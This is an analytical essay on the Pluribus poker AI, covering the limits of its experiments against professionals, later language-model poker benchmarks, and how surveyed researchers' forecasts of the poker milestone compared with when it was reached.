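Brown had doubted that such a test could work. In an early 2017 interview with Pempus, *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max*, he said that in a game with one AI and five humans, it was "not really feasible to measure" whether the AI was better. Even a perfect player can lose if the others collude, intentionally or not.

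The aliases and the rule against collusion only partly addressed the risk that the humans would gang up on Pluribus. If they did, the match understated its strength. The second experiment removed this risk by putting only one human at the table.

That format has its own weakness, because all five copies of Pluribus used the same strategy. Brown and Sandholm reply that the copies could not collude intentionally, since Pluribus does not identify its opponents or adapt to them. But strategies that develop together can work well together without intentional collusion, as DORA's probably did in Diplomacy.

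The five-human match helps to answer this worry, because Pluribus appears to have done well as the only copy among humans. If its success had depended on playing with copies of itself, it should have struggled there, as DORA did when it was the only copy among six SearchBots.

### Did the humans have time to find its flaws?

Programs sometimes beat experts at first but lose once people have studied them. Brown and Sandholm note that this happened in the video games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft 2*. Facebook AI argues that thousands of hands over several days gave the professionals "ample time" to adapt. Pluribus's corrected results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days.

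Seven of the 13 professionals played fewer than 3,000 hands, and one played only 488. The professionals also could not discuss the program with each other. Libratus's opponents could share ideas, and by the end of their first week they had almost drawn level after finding that it responded poorly to certain bet sizes. Libratus then improved its responses overnight, but Pluribus was not updated this way during its matches.

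Elias did find flaws in an earlier version. It bluffed too often and had other bad habits, according to a press report that gwern quoted in the Reddit discussion *Pluribus*. The researchers took suggestions from Elias and other players, then modified and retrained it. Elias said of the later version that "you couldn't find any holes". Pluribus learned without records of human games, but its makers used human advice to improve it.

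In comments quoted in the same discussion, Brown wrote that the professionals had found no weaknesses and did not seem to expect to find any with more time. Another commenter reported that one participant disagreed and thought Pluribus "definitely had holes". gwern replied that nobody had exploited them. The steady results support Brown's view for a match of this length, but they don't show whether players could find weaknesses after months of study.

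### Conditions the experiments did not test

All the opponents were strong, and Pluribus does not adapt to exploit weaker ones. In 2017 Brown told Pempus that humans still had an edge in exploiting weak players. A professional might therefore win more than Pluribus at a table full of amateurs. Brown and Sandholm reply that existing methods for exploiting opponents need too many hands of play to be competitive with humans, and that a program that departs from a balanced strategy can itself be exploited. This explains why they did not make Pluribus adapt, but it does not show how Pluribus would compare with professionals at a weaker table.

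Everyone also started each hand with 100 big blinds, the standard amount to bring to a table. In an ordinary cash game, chips carry over from one hand to the next, so some players have far more than others. Resetting the stacks let Brown and Sandholm treat each hand as a separate sample. The experiments therefore tested a common starting position, not tournaments or games with very large or small stacks. Brown guessed in 2017 that Libratus would do at least as well with other stack sizes, but Libratus was a two-player program.

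### The withheld code and the authors' companies

Brown and Sandholm withheld the code to protect commercial poker, so nobody outside the project could settle these questions with a rematch. In comments that gwern quotes, Brown said the poker world would not be happy with a release because six-player no-limit is so popular. Brown and Sandholm did publish an outline of the code and the hands from the five-human match.

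Both authors disclosed ownership interests in Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, and code licensed to these companies made up most of Pluribus. Facebook, which employed Brown, paid the players. The authors and their backers stood to benefit from an impressive result, and the companies had a commercial reason to keep the code private. These interests make the lack of an independent test more important, though they are not evidence that anything was wrong with the experiments.

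The stated reason for secrecy is still plausible. Brown said making a superhuman poker program had become "quite inexpensive", so a public copy could have spread quickly to online games.

### Later tests of AI at poker

More recent tests have mostly used the two-player game. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which programs play against GTO Wizard AI, made by a company that sells poker training tools. In 2022 GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands.

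In March 2026 they published results for general-purpose language models, which played 5,000 two-player hands each without outside tools. All of them lost. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands after correction with AIVAT. The older GPT-4 lost 136, about twice as much as a program that folds whenever it can. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 percent of its own hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. It also reraised before the shared cards were dealt only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could tell what it held. Silver Bulletin's *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker* had earlier described an informal test of ChatGPT at a no-limit cash game.

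By May 2026, *PokerSkill* reported that language models can play "expert-level" poker without extra training or specialised solvers. Its evaluations also used 5,000 hands and AIVAT, a correction for luck that reduces the number of hands needed, with GTO Wizard's program as the opponent. Frontier models cost $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands to run, so the correction saved a great deal of money as well as time.

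These results show that general-purpose models are catching up at two-player poker, but they provide little evidence about the six-player game. GTO Wizard AI can play with more than two players and different stack sizes, so it handles a wider range of games than the version of Pluribus that faced the professionals. But Provost and colleagues report only two-player results for it. They plan to extend the benchmark to more players, which would let researchers compare programs in multiplayer games without hiring professionals.

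## When was AI expected to master the game, and who was right?

Brown's 2017 forecast missed by about five months, while Sandholm had not expected the result in his lifetime. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates that were between half a year and two years too late, depending on how one combines their answers. When a similar group was asked the same question in 2022, the typical answer was 2027, although Pluribus had arguably reached the milestone in 2019.

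### Two forecasts from the same project

In February 2017, just after Libratus won its match, Brown told Pempus that with minor improvements to the program, "you'd be able to see it beating humans at six-max within two years". The Pluribus paper appeared in July 2019, about five months after those two years ended. Strictly, the forecast was wrong, but it was unusually close for a prediction about research.

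Brown was less accurate about how AI would master the game. He thought Libratus's techniques already worked well with more than two players, and that the main obstacle was measuring the result. The forum member sganzfri was more accurate in predicting in 2015 that six-player play would need new algorithms, because Pluribus depended on its depth-limited search.

Brown also had an advantage over other forecasters because he went on to build the program himself, so his near miss is weak evidence about whether an outsider could have predicted the date.

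Sandholm, who worked on the same project, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Scientific American, he did not believe at the time of the Libratus match that AI could do as well against more players. His remark about his lifetime is a recollection from 2019, without a date or probability, so nobody can score it as they can Brown's forecast. People announcing a breakthrough also have some reason to stress how unlikely it seemed. If the recollection is accurate, Sandholm, a professor, and Brown, a doctoral student, disagreed by decades despite having the same evidence.

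Even the next match was hard to predict. Before Libratus played the professionals, it was beating Claudico by 10 to 12 big blinds per 100 hands. Humans had beaten Claudico by about 9, so subtracting the two scores gave Libratus an expected edge of one to three. It won by 14.7. Brown explained to Pempus that the humans had beaten Claudico largely by finding and exploiting its weaknesses. Libratus had beaten it by slightly more without trying to exploit anything, so the subtraction greatly underestimated its strength. Forecasters of six-player poker didn't have even a misleading score like this to work from.

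### What researchers predicted in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. They contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Each saw only a few of the milestones, and 37 answered the question of when AI would play poker "well enough to win the World Series of Poker".

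The combined forecast gave this milestone a 50 percent chance of being feasible within 3.6 years, or by about the start of 2020. Only one of the 32 milestones had an earlier date. The forecast for beating the best humans at Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down towers with a catapult, was three years. The poker forecast was fairly bold, because no program had yet beaten top professionals even at two-player no-limit poker.

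Respondents disagreed a lot, which the single figure of 3.6 years doesn't show. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) breaks down the answers. Grace and colleagues had asked 20 of the 37 how many years it would take for the chance of AI mastering the game to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The median answers were 1, 3 and 5.5 years. Three years after the survey was about June 2019, almost exactly when Pluribus appeared.

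The other 17 gave the probability that the milestone would be feasible in 10, 20 and 50 years, and their median answers were 70, 90 and 99 percent. These fit a constant chance of about 11 percent a year, which would bring the cumulative probability past 50 percent only in early 2022. The question suited poker badly because its earliest year was 2026, and most people in the first group expected success well before then.

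Individual views differed even more. At least one respondent in the first group put the 90 percent date at zero years, which implies that the milestone was already feasible in 2016. Sandholm was not the only pessimist, since at least one respondent in the second group saw no chance of it within 20 years.

The two ways to combine such answers both start by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three numbers. Grace and colleagues then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues took the median of each of the two numbers that define a curve's shape and spread, which makes extreme answers matter less. The table gives the dates, in decimal years, at which each method reaches a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance. Pluribus appeared at about 2019.5.

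| Method | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 2017.9 | 2020.1 | 2025.0 |
| Median of the curves' parameters | 2019.6 | 2021.4 | 2023.8 |

(The captions in *Forecasting AI Progress* call the last date the 90 percent date, but the column headings and the matching chart show that it is 75 percent.)

Pluribus arrived about seven months before the median forecast from the first method, well inside the range the researchers thought likely. With the second method, it arrived almost two years before the median forecast, and the researchers gave slightly less than a 25 percent chance of success by then. Zhang and colleagues chose the second method because earlier research had found it generally more accurate. It did worse on poker, but one milestone is too little evidence to show which method is better.

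One good forecast out of 32 could also be luck. The same researchers also expected AI to master Angry Birds early, but it still had not done so in 2023. They were far too pessimistic about the milestone of outperforming professional testers on all Atari games. By the median method, they gave AI a 50% chance of reaching it by late 2033, but Zhang and colleagues judge that DeepMind's program Agent57 did so in March 2020.

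The 2016 forecasts implied that about four of the milestones Zhang and colleagues analysed would be met by the start of 2022. Zhang and colleagues counted two, poker and Atari, which is within the margin of error. The forecasters were therefore not clearly too optimistic or too pessimistic overall, though they were wrong about which milestones would come first.

### Did Pluribus play well enough to win the World Series?

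Zhang and colleagues counted the poker milestone as met in July 2019. The writer Scott Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that three judges agreed. Both accounts rest on Pluribus's victory over top professionals, who, Alexander points out, included a World Series champion. But Pluribus did not play in the World Series or any other tournament.

The question leaves unclear which World Series tournament a program should be able to win, and the series includes several kinds of poker. Most respondents probably had in mind the main event, which is no-limit Texas hold'em. "Well enough to win" is also vague. Luck matters so much in a single tournament that amateurs have won the main event, and even the best player in a field of thousands will probably lose. If the phrase only requires a realistic chance of winning, Pluribus's general level of play was surely high enough, but it is unclear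 whether it could have played well under tournament conditions.

The main event usually seats more than six players at a table. The forced bets rise over time, so players may have anything from a few big blinds to several hundred. Pluribus started every hand with 100 big blinds. Players who lose all their chips are out, and prizes depend on finishing order.

Tournament prizes change what counts as good play. Suppose three equally skilled players have the same number of chips, and the prizes are $50, $30 and $20. Each can expect to win $33.33 on average. Now suppose two of them bet all their chips on a hand that each has a 50 percent chance of winning. The loser gets $20. The winner has two-thirds of all the chips, and so about a two-thirds chance of first prize and otherwise takes second, for an average of $43.33. Before the hand is decided, each of the two can therefore expect $31.67, which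 is $1.67 less than if they had not bet, while the third player's expected winnings rise by $3.33. The bet is fair in chips but lowers both bettors' expected winnings, so a program that maximises chips, as Pluribus does, would sometimes take risks that a good tournament player avoids.

The opponents would have been easier, because the main event attracts many amateurs, although Pluribus does not adapt to exploit them.

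These differences matter less than they seem to, because the respondents were asked when a winning program would be "feasible", not when one would actually win. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the program in less than a year if it chose to. A laboratory could have computed 50 blueprints, for different numbers of chips, for about $7,200 (about $144 each), although tables with more players would have cost more. It would also have had to replace chips with estimates of prize money. Nobody demonstrated this in 2019, but it looks like less than a year's work for the team that built Pluribus, so the judges' verdict is reasonable.

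The same definition also makes the 2016 forecast look a little worse, because it counts the milestone as feasible once a laboratory could build the program within a year, even if nobody has built it yet. In 2018, Brown, Sandholm and their colleagues published the main ideas behind Pluribus's search and its faster learning. If the milestone was feasible by mid-2018, the forecast of early 2020 was about a year and a half too late.

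Judges have disagreed about other milestones. Zhang and colleagues count the Atari milestone as met in 2020, but Alexander still listed it as unmet about three years later. For the video game *StarCraft 2*, the researchers had to predict when AI would beat the best human players at least half the time. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15 percent of players on the European server, but Zhang and colleagues did not count this because it had not beaten the best players. The poker question did not require AI to beat the best players. If it had, Loeliger's near-tie with Pluribus would have made the verdict much less certain.

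### Predicting something that had already happened

Zhang and colleagues left poker out of their own 2019 survey because they considered the milestone met. In the summer of 2022, Grace repeated all the original questions, including the one on poker, so that the answers would be comparable. About 740 researchers took part, only 45 of whom had also answered in 2016. Alexander gives their median date for the poker milestone as 2027.

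Alexander's median for the 2016 survey is 2019, which matches the three-year answer from the group that was asked for dates. The median date in the 2022 survey was eight years later, the largest delay among the 32 milestones, for which the median delay was three years. The 2022 respondents also expected AI to sort images into unfamiliar categories and write simple sorting programs in 2025, although Alexander judges that it could do both by 2021.

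Perhaps many respondents had not heard of Pluribus. Most machine-learning researchers do not work on games, and someone who knew only that poker was difficult might well have guessed that AI would need a few more years. This explanation is less convincing for the sorting programs, because machine-learning researchers probably knew what AI could do with code.

Respondents may also have read the question more strictly than the judges did. Someone who knew about Pluribus might reasonably have assumed that a survey about the future was asking for something harder, such as winning a real tournament. Alexander considers whether the question was an "unfair trick", but notes that respondents could answer zero years and that a few did.

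He tests this idea with five other milestones, which the judges thought ChatGPT met when it came out three months after the survey. No AI had met them when the researchers answered, and the researchers expected them to take between four and ten years. Their forecasts could therefore be far too late even when there was no old result to confuse them. They may also have read the milestones more strictly than the judges did, and demanded more of an AI that writes school essays or answers factual questions.

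Alexander's preferred explanation is that forecasters habitually give the same number of years whenever they are asked. He compares this to Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that people always seem to expect transformative AI in about 30 years. A researcher who wants to say that a problem is hard but solvable might say "five years" in 2016 and again in 2022. The 2016 answer may look prescient and the 2022 answer foolish, although neither involved much knowledge of the problem.

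If this habit alone explained the changes, every date would have moved six years later between the surveys. The median moved three, so the explanation seems about half right. For poker, it predicts 2025, not 2027. The remaining two years could easily be chance, since the 2016 figure is based on 20 people's answers.

Most likely, some researchers did not know about Pluribus, others did not think it counted, and neither group had a particular date in mind for poker, so they gave a number that sounded reasonable. A follow-up question about whether any program had already met the milestone would help to separate these explanations.

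The exercise also casts doubt on the success of the 2016 poker forecast. According to Alexander, the order in which the researchers expected AI to reach the milestones correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. If they mostly gave short times for tasks that sounded easy, the poker forecast may have been accurate because progress happened to match their usual guess.

Grace and a larger team repeated the survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers, with about 250 estimates for each task. The survey again included all 32 original milestones, whether or not AI had already met them. Compared with 2022, 21 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year earlier. Poker was not among the few tasks expected to take more than ten years, but a shift of one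 year would still have left its 2027 date well in the future.

### How much did the milestone matter?

In 2017 Brown called Libratus, which played only the two-player game, "the holy grail of poker AI". In 2019 he told Scientific American that the team could leave poker behind after Pluribus "because this was the final milestone". He was describing his own programs both times, and the later claim suggests that Libratus was less of an endpoint than "holy grail" implied.

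"Final" is fair in the sense that AI had now reached the top level in the most popular form of poker, but there was still work to do, since nobody had tested Pluribus in tournaments or against weak players.

Researchers outside the project were also impressed. Michael Wellman, who had considered the outcome uncertain, called the result "a pretty big deal—certainly a notable milestone", and Julian Togelius used almost the same words. Wellman thought Pluribus mattered because it settled a practical question that theory had left open.

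Brown claimed more broadly that Pluribus was the first major benchmark success outside games between two players or two teams, and that it showed AI could do well "even in a general setting". Being the first such success explains why specialists cared about the result. But one game is not enough to support the claim about general settings, and the later trouble with self-play in Diplomacy is evidence against it.

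Wellman and Togelius both study games, so they were well placed to see why going from two players to six was difficult. The 2022 survey suggests that the typical machine learning researcher may not have heard of Pluribus, in which case poker's "final milestone" went largely unnoticed outside the study of games.
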